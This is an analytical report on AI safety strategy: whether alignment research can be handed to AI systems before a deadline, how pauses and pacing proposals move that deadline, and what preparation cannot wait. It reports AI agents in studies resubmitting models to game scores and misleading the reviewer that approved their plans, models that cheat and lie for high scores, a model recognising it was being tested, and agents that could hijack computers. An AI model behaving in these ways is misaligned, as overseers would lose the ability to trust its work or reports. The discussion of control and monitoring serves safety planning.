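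The case for studying real systems has grown stronger since 2022, because researchers can now examine agents that cheat on tests and break out of their restrictions, which nobody could do a decade ago. But access to these systems doesn't show how long it takes to develop the concepts needed to understand them.

### The plan for crunch time

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems more of the safety work as the systems improve. Early systems would help people control and align the next generation, which would help with the one after that. Each step has to be very reliable, because if every generation has a 95% chance of being aligned, the chance that ten in a row are aligned is only about 60%.

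Many people who worry about AI dismiss using it for alignment research as asking the source of the problem to solve it. Cotra replies that people have often done something similar, as when police used cars to catch criminals who used cars to get away. She adds that much alignment research looks like the programming and machine learning that AI already does well. When she gave the interview in October 2025, her friends who were getting large speed-ups from AI were safety researchers. She is also fairly confident that people can use control techniques to get useful work out of early systems without being sure of the systems' motives.

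Cotra thinks the plan can work only if crunch time lasts at least six months or a year without a drastic slowdown. If AI goes from helpful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, people probably won't notice in time.

AI systems could also gain abilities in an unhelpful order. Early systems might be very good at making new models learn from less data and poor at everything else, including safety research. Developers would then have months of notice but no useful help, until the narrow systems found a design that suddenly produced a far more general system. Cotra's partial answer is that a system good at AI research could work on its own missing skills.

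*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* describes a scenario in which a group of cautious developers with a small lead pauses dangerous research at the right moment and runs hundreds of thousands of AI copies on alignment. In the post's simple model, 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from an AI system are assumed to achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's time. The chips that trained the system could produce about 20 million tokens a second, which would match 200,000 researchers. At that rate, the chips could do Soares's 900 divisible person-years of work in less than two days, if the work split into small enough pieces.

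The chains are much harder to speed up. A single copy might produce 50 tokens a second. If the 100 tokens have to come one after another, that copy works at half human speed and needs 50 years to finish a 25-year chain. But the post also predicts that such systems will think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. At 10 times human speed, the chain takes two and a half years, which is too long for a one-year crunch time. At 100 times, it takes three months. For a long chain, the speed of each copy therefore matters far more than the number of copies. Steps that need a long training run would still take months, which is part of Trammell's case for a ceiling on parallel research.

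Even if AI systems will soon do nearly all the research, people's work now could still matter a lot if AI multiplies it rather than adding to it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* traces the opposite conclusion, that this work hardly matters, to an "additive" picture. Suppose people do 100 units of research before crunch time and AI then does 10,000. If the two add up, doubling the human work raises the total by about 1%. But AI may instead multiply what people have already understood by 100, in which case doubling the early work doubles the total, from 10,000 to 20,000.

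How much human help AI systems need with alignment research probably depends on the task. They need little help to search for a better training method once they have a trustworthy score to improve, but much more if someone first has to work out what to measure.

### How much labour companies would redirect

Cotra thinks the most likely reason the plan would fail is that companies won't carry it out. Wiblin points out in his summary of the interview that no company has said what share of its AI labour it would move to safety in crunch time. Cotra can imagine a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers putting 100 of them on safety.

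If λ is 0.5, moving half of the workforce to safety research, which takes it from 100 researchers to 50,000, makes that research about 22 times as fast. The company's other AI research slows by only about 29%, so a year of progress there would take about 17 months. But Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when crunch time begins, so a company that did this alone would soon fall behind.

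Companies could agree to move the same share, but competition law may forbid it. A government could require it, but inspectors would have to tell safety research from ordinary AI research, and few officials have the technical knowledge. Large companies are also bad at changing direction suddenly. Cotra would like them to raise the share in steps as AI improves, so that the last step isn't huge. A stated number would make it easier to hold them to the plan, though OpenAI reportedly never gave its earlier alignment team anything close to the 20% of computing power it had promised.

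Donors who want to pay for AI labour themselves face other obstacles. Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, thought it might need to spend billions of dollars on AI labour very quickly. The company with the best system might refuse to sell access, or charge more than a charity could pay. She suggested owning computer chips, or shares in the companies that make them, so that the fund would grow if prices rose. Grant decisions could also be slow. A grant usually started with a junior employee and passed up through two to four layers of approval, and she doubted this process would suit a billion-dollar grant.

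### AI researchers with a score to improve

Some of the best evidence for the plan comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in small AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards).

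Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. It combined three to five tests and was zero if the method failed to improve on any one of them. A method also had to avoid significantly damaging the model's mathematics, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions.

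The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each, their best method also beat the original model on a test they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety for ideas. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 in total, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing a score or getting a second try, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

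A more informative comparison for judging whether the agents need human guidance is between thirty runs in which they began with a human idea and thirty in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in AI usage, excluding the chips for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

A smaller experiment came closer to the companies' plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt scored 65% in the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but the score measures only the ten faults.

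Soares could accept all these results without changing his mind, because they concern work that can be divided. Each attempt took half an hour and produced a numerical result. On this kind of work, the agents even seemed to build on each other's efforts. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from reading each other's results on sycophancy, their score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though that was a single run.

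Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days. Each attempt to fix one would then take much longer, and alignment could improve more slowly than AI's other abilities. If nobody has written a test for a fault, the agents have no score to improve.

### AI researchers without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a very different task. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to answer it in a paper good enough for a leading conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and extra money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the results.

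One question, which is close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

Both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computers and wrote up everything without much help. They began with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

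The agents also responded badly to criticism. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and kept going instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the answers to questions they had already answered themselves. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were poor enough that this didn't affect the verdict. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers. The result may not last, since even for this round, nine of eleven collaborators wrongly predicted beforehand that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

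Because both studies used the same model, the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. Opus 4.8 did well when it could compare its attempts by score and badly when it had to judge them for itself. A long chain of research depends heavily on that judgement, because a mistake in an early step can spoil all the later ones. But six days is very short compared with 25 years, and neither study tested anything like the chains Soares has in mind.

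According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano thinks AI capabilities will probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research, as it has already automated mathematics. He also says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. So even if research can be divided up as well as he thinks, people may have trouble trusting the work that AI systems produce.

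### Whether people could check the results in time

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. But Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the count would not include any trick it can't recognise. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

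Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the plan could fail even if the AI systems doing the research aren't secretly working against people. Somebody eventually has to combine the evidence into one judgement about whether the next system is safe. Experts can't easily check that judgement, because a direct test would give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model, and decide how much it reveals.

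Even when each piece of evidence is sound, a company can combine them incorrectly. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases, but if they have the same blind spot, all three will miss it once in ten. A company that wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous system by a factor of 100. Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of a model to share more blind spots than human researchers do.

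They also expect the remaining errors to be harder to find. People train AI systems to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some won't look like human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Researchers in other sciences correct such errors through later experiments, but in alignment they may not correct them until after a company has released a dangerous system.

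One possible solution is to train AI systems on research that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to research they can't. Another is to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think the second approach still lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share weaknesses.

Checking also takes time. Experts needed days to review each paper in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. One person spending two days on each of the 1,601 attempts in Anthropic's study would need about 14 years of work. Chen and colleagues could avoid this because they did most of the sorting by score. Without a trusted score, a late rush needs many expert reviewers as well as many AI researchers.

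When each research step depends on the one before, the reviews also have to happen in sequence. Suppose AI finishes each of ten steps almost instantly, but people need two weeks to check a step before the next can safely begin. The reviews take 20 weeks, more than a third of a one-year crunch time, and dividing the steps among more reviewers doesn't shorten that time. Cotra sees a choice between slowing everything down with checks and relying on systems that might use that trust to take power.

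Researchers can do some of the checking in advance. If they spend the years before crunch time writing tests for faults that don't yet have any, and agreeing on what evidence would convince them, they might cut each review from two weeks to one. Over ten reviews, that would save ten weeks when time matters most.

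## Whether slowing AI development can move the deadline

Unlike people facing an asteroid, AI developers set their own deadline, so they can postpone it by building more slowly, without solving alignment first.

### What a delay does to the test

If developers put off the deadline by d months after the warning, W grows by d and the slack grows with it:

slack = W + d − M − S

The earlier example with 12 months of warning had a slack of −9 months. A 12-month delay would raise the slack to 3 months, so nobody would have needed to start before the warning.

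Slowing down gains less time if rivals keep going. If only the leader stops, the deadline moves by at most its lead over the nearest rival, because that rival will still develop the dangerous capability. Cotra expects the leading companies to be about a month apart when crunch time begins, so if the leader alone stopped for a year, the deadline would move by roughly a month.

The necessary work also has to continue during the delay. If a pause shuts down the computers that safety researchers use, or donors stop giving because they think the emergency is over, the sequence of remaining steps will be just as long when the delay ends.

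A delay before the warning is different because it usually postpones the warning too. Suppose ministers will accept the danger only when they see AI doing most of a company's research. A year's pause before that point postpones both the warning and the deadline, so W stays the same and only people already working on the problem gain time.

### The same twelve months, early and late

Suppose the deadline is 24 months away. In 20 months a company will have AI that can replace its researchers, and four months later that AI will have built a successor nobody can control. Three tasks need doing:

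- **Repairing the AI researcher.** Staff can't start until the system exists. Moving them takes a month, and several rounds of testing and retraining take another 12.
- **Passing a law and training its auditors.** This takes 34 months from today, as in the earlier example where nobody trains auditors until the law applies.
- **Finishing a chain of theory.** People are already working on it and need another 60 months.

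The table shows the months to spare for each task. A minus sign means a shortfall.

| Task | No delay | Twelve-month delay now | Twelve-month delay once the AI researcher exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | −9 | −9 | 3 |
| Law and auditors | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| Theory | −36 | −24 | −24 |

The late delay leaves enough time for the repair but not for the theory. The early delay doesn't help with the repair, because the company still has only four months between getting the system and losing control of it.

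The late delay also lets people use the AI researcher's labour. When the system arrives in month 20, the theory still needs 40 months of human work. If AI did that work four times as fast, it would take 10 months, and the late delay allows 16. With the early delay, the remaining 28 months of work would take seven months, but only four would be available. This assumes that people can trust the AI's work, which is far from certain.

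On these numbers, the early delay never helps more than the late one, because a month of delay helps work already under way by the same amount whenever it comes. But the late delay is much harder to arrange. Companies would have to stop when a few more weeks of research might put them permanently ahead, and governments would have about four months to agree. The ozone treaty took 25 months from the start of formal talks to come into force.

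An early delay can make a later one possible. Twelve extra months now would move the deadline to month 36. The law would be in force by month 34, so officials could use it to order a second delay. Without the early delay, the law would come into force ten months after the deadline, too late to order one.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours a late delay. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can study only its precursors. In his model, progress then speeds up greatly for some weeks or months, while they examine the real system, and stays fast for about another year, until the easier problems run out.

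On these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In some versions, speeding up progress toward AGI even helps, because the productive period then comes sooner.

He wants the pause to be short because waiting costs lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

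(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would fall to one in three.

The comparison is much less extreme for a one-year wait. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile, roughly, if it raises the chance of success by more than a fortieth of its current value, for instance from 80% to more than 82%. Researchers might manage that easily in their first year with a new system but struggle to in their tenth.

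Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now and leaves future generations to later work. That choice matters because he showed in 2003 that someone who counts future people equally could accept very long delays to make extinction less likely. He also assumes the rates of safety progress rather than measuring them. If alignment needs as many successive theoretical advances as Soares fears, the year after AGI arrives won't be enough. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, rejects the argument outright in *full speed ahead* as accelerationism.

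One version of Bostrom's model replaces the fixed pause with repeated safety tests. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. He notes that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked his own industry to slow down before AI reaches critical capabilities. He thought spending "an extra year or two" on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

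He had not supported the pause that others proposed in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compared learning about alignment from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers have something to study. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

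His plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to start setting standards themselves because legislation is slow. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not use the delay to get ahead.

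In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) added a proposed law whose provisions include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and security, as La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

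These measures would move the deadline by much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to the superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

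In the same model, the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run waits, so the company loses very little time. A planner should therefore enter in the formula how many months the deadline moves, which can be far fewer than the months of delay a company announces. All these estimates are uncertain, and the one for the legal wait rests on the generous assumption that the wait covers every small improvement to an AI model.

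Amodei presents the 14 days as a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop.

### Plan A's extra decade

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, a member of the team, says development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

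Kokotajlo explained the length in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised. He expects that developers will have to stop several times before reaching superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. A misaligned system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so quick testing wouldn't reveal them all. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade alone. Plan A, which combines an early delay with a late one, therefore has developers pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top experts, and use huge numbers of those systems for the rest of the research.

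Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the other's. Kokotajlo's team thinks this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. Developers would publish their research methods, so a secret project using smuggled chips would struggle to keep up.

If the deal collapsed, however, the delay could make the last stage more dangerous. Companies would have kept adding chips, and Kokotajlo thinks they might resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had. If the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, a final stretch that would have taken a year would take less than four months with 10 times the power and about five weeks with 100 times. The delay would still have given people doing theory extra years, but those who needed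 to study the final systems would have lost most of their time.

Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal if the deal breaks down. That would restore the earlier pace, but it is hard to imagine a government destroying its newest computers just as it starts to fear that its rival is racing ahead.

The team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it happens. Semafor's *View* said the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside self-interest. Multiplying a ten-year delay by the team's odds gives an average of six months to two years, but that average is a poor basis for planning because by far the most likely result is no such delay.

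### Whether China would slow down too

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common assumption that Chinese companies would carry on and take the lead if American ones slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6–7 months behind, and would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets.

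If Chinese developers kept up their present speed during a twelve-month American pause, the deadline would move by only 6–7 months. If the pause left them with little new to copy, the deadline could move by nearly the full twelve. The actual delay would probably be somewhere in between, since some of what they could copy is already public.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore suggests beginning with American regulation and extending it abroad later. But Lifland thinks alignment requires a delay of many years, which is longer than a lead of months allows. This explains much of his disagreement with Amodei, who says little about international agreement in his second essay. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume slowly if the talks fail.

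### Those who would not slow down, or not yet

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worry about losing new cures and cheap robotic labour if AI development slows. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they take seriously an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked for the tools to slow automated AI research, but they do not call for a slowdown now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues are unsure that a slowdown would do more good than harm, particularly if governments wrote the rules badly.

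They would instead prepare the option to slow down. Governments would decide in advance how much automation of AI research is too dangerous, and fund technology that lets countries verify compliance with an agreement. If companies crossed the threshold, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the use of existing AI. This preparation would shorten the slowdown's mobilisation lag, the time needed to put it into effect. It would be a good compromise if the warning came early enough for governments to use the option.

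Other opponents of a slowdown distrust the people asking for it. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can afford the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors can. It adds that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and that the feared disaster never happened. The point about costs is a reasonable objection to audits and paperwork, but a waiting period for the most advanced models mainly restricts the leading companies. The GPT-2 episode is a good reason to ask for evidence of danger, and there is more of that evidence in 2026, since AI agents have broken into real organisations.

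Some critics think slowing down is far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, thezvi reports. He now sits on OpenAI's board, though Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says he was speaking for himself.

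### How far promises to slow down have held

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Seven months later Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible, because a company that stops alone barely moves the deadline when its rivals are close behind. But rivals are likely to be close behind as the deadline nears, so under the new policy Anthropic is unlikely to pause when a pause would be most useful.

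OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. If every company had such a clause, one careless company could free all the others from their promises.

The companies paused some work in the summer of 2026, but only for weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI then released its Astra model even though the people testing it had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Astra had recognised that it was being tested in about half the tests.

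Anthropic and OpenAI have partly kept their promises to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic said it would give six METR employees access like that of its own staff, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Mother Jones points out that the companies still decide how much outsiders may see. Companies will find it hard to believe a rival has slowed down if that rival chooses what the inspectors look at.

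Governments have promised even less. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Later that month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei praised the White House for the hotline and for encouraging further cooperation, but reported no agreement on pace. The hotline may help each government learn of the other's accidents sooner, which would lengthen the warning a little, but it doesn't oblige either to slow down.

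## Which parts of AI safety cannot wait

Governments and companies have so far agreed only to short delays, so a planner has to ask which safety work would be finished in time without a long one. That depends largely on how much of the work people could hand over to advanced AI.

### The case for leaving everything except alignment

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a sceptic who sees no reason to prepare now for any problem except alignment. The sceptic argues that most other problems, such as controlling new weapons or sharing out resources in space, will arise after superintelligence exists. A misaligned superintelligence would take over, so those problems would no longer matter, and people could ask an aligned one to solve them.

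MacAskill and Moorhouse think some work can wait. If AI will soon be much better at discovering drugs, people who search for them by hand today make a difference only until it arrives. They would also mostly put off preparing for nanotechnology and for technology that changes what people want, because they expect both to come late in the *intelligence explosion*, the period of very fast progress after AI begins to do most research. They would still like a few people to become experts in these areas now.

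The drug example supports the sceptic only in part. AI may find a promising molecule in an afternoon, but doctors will still have to give it to patients and wait for the results. Someone who wants new drugs quickly could prepare hospitals and staff for large trials now and leave the search until later.

### Problems that arrive before the help

The sceptic assumes that help will come before the problem does. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue convincingly that this may not hold if a small group uses AI to seize a country. They expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because an AI system needs less ability to help people who already have some power than to take over alone. Once the group is in control, nobody else can ask a later superintelligence to restore the old government, because the group will control the superintelligence too.

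MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that AI will damage public debate before anyone can use AI to govern it well. This worry is less convincing, because the same systems can correct false beliefs. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least a couple of months. Some of the help is therefore available as soon as the problem appears, although people still have to choose to use it.

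### Chances that disappear

Some problems arrive late, but people can only deal with them early. Countries are now settling what the law allows autonomous weapons to do, and their decisions may affect how many drones they build later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost unchanged since 1967, so they think a new agreement could still apply during an intelligence explosion.

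However, a treaty can last without settling much. The 1967 treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but since 2015 American law has let companies own what they mine there. A country with superintelligence might find similar ways around a new treaty. Early rules are worth some effort, but probably less than the 1967 treaty's long survival suggests.

Rivals may also be able to agree to share power only while none of them knows who will win, because the winner will have no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. A government would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them.

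Whether a deal is possible depends on how confident each side is of winning. Suppose a government values a share of the world's resources by its square root, so that the first tenth is worth much more to it than the last. If it thinks its chance of winning everything is p, it will accept any certain share larger than p². Two governments that each see a 70% chance of winning will each want at least 49%, so a deal is just possible. If each sees an 80% chance, each will want at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both. Even if they signed a deal, something would have to make the winner keep its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard to arrange. The opportunity for a deal is temporary, but it may not exist even now.

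AI researchers have influence now because companies need them. They could act together and refuse to work for any developer that crossed certain lines. They will lose most of this influence when AI can do their jobs, and no later technology would give it back, so this part of the argument against waiting is strong.

### Delays that AI would not shorten

People and institutions would still take time to act even if AI did the research instantly. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the US drug regulator met to discuss Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Better analysis would not have shortened the notice period, but a legislature could, so a planner should check which delays are physical and which are rules that someone could change beforehand.

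Election dates are harder to move. The next American president takes office in January 2029. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think likely, it is already too late to influence who will be president then. On Ord's median of 2038, voters will have three more presidential elections first.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people should work now on whatever AI will be worst at speeding up later. Her main example is physical protection against engineered diseases, including stocks of protective equipment and vaccines. An AI system might design an excellent mask but be bad at running the factories that have to make billions of them. Mask production in 2020 shows how much preparation matters. 3M had kept spare machines for emergencies and doubled its output of N95 masks in about two months, but it expected to need up to a year to double it again.

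Cotra's other example is public agreement. She thinks it takes years before politicians would consider an unfamiliar idea, such as a treaty under which the United States and China slow AI down and use much of their computing power for safety. AI could help draft the treaty, but people from both countries would still have to meet and approve it. Wiblin suggested scheduling the diplomats' meetings before there is a deal to discuss.

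She also expects some delay in theoretical research, because an answer may need three or four ideas that have to be found one after another, however many AI systems are looking for them.

### Work that changes the help itself

MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour early work that makes AI useful sooner or gives more people access to it. For example, researchers could collect the data an AI system would need for a particular problem. If crunch time lasts 12 months, getting useful help two months earlier makes a large difference. But work that makes AI more useful for safety may also make it more capable in general and bring the deadline closer, so MacAskill and Moorhouse favour it only where it doesn't increase other catastrophic risks.

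Helping officials use AI has less of this drawback. Civil servants who handle sensitive material often can't use the best models because of purchasing and privacy rules. Cotra compares the likely result to companies driving fast cars while their regulators follow in horse-drawn buggies. A government can change those rules and train its staff ahead of time.

Developers also have to decide how an AI adviser should behave. A company can rewrite its instructions to a model in a day, but only after somebody has worked out what those instructions should be. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if it has to obey both the American president and the constitution, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. It would be better for people to argue about that before a president gives such an order.

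### Protecting a model from a foreign state

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND. *Security*, a 2025 talk about data centres, explains that a developer at level 1 can stop only amateurs, while level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals or insiders. Level 5 is meant to stop a powerful state that has made the developer a priority target.

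*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what level 5 would require. They wrote the draft for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading AI companies. They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The company would keep the model on a network with no outside connection, in windowless rooms shielded to stop radio signals leaking out. It would also physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a thief would need almost four months to copy a one-terabyte model.

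A company can't add these protections in a hurry. Builders have to install the shielding during construction. Chip-makers need years to develop chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them, so Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach chip-makers during the design stage. Some protections may take more than money and time. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned, and private employers may need the government's help to vet their staff well enough.

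No one has measured how long all this takes. The Task Force began in March 2025. Its targets are for AI companies to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests, as a rough guess, that the research could take five years. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says many people predict AGI within one to three years. If they are right, the model could be ready before the protection meant for it.

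We have better evidence on how long it takes to write a standard. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that none existed specifically for AI data centres. In July 2026 an agenda from NIST (2026), the American standards agency, listed talks on the Task Force's level 5, a RAND standard for level 3 and a government framework. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, NIST was accepting comments on its own draft until 25 September. That deadline fell about 28 months after RAND defined the levels, and NIST still had to finish the standard before companies could follow it.

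In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states. He proposes that the government develop the tools now and decide later when to use them, to avoid slowing companies down before the danger justifies it. The government would begin with small, secure data centres that run models but don't do the main training. These could also take in a model that turned out to be dangerous after a company trained it. A full-sized centre would cost tens of billions of dollars.

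### Checking that other countries keep an agreement

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used inspection system has had no known major failure. That record is encouraging, even though it wouldn't include violations that inspectors missed.

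All the strongest systems followed weaker ones. International inspectors used to concentrate on the nuclear sites that countries declared, and Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite their visits. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their medium-range missiles before allowing them for long-range missiles, which mattered more to them. The dates show how long some of these steps took:

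| Step | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger rules for nuclear inspectors | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Approval of a new model agreement, May 1997 | About 6 years |
| START, on long-range weapons | Talks begin, June 1982 | Treaty in force, December 1994 | 12½ years |
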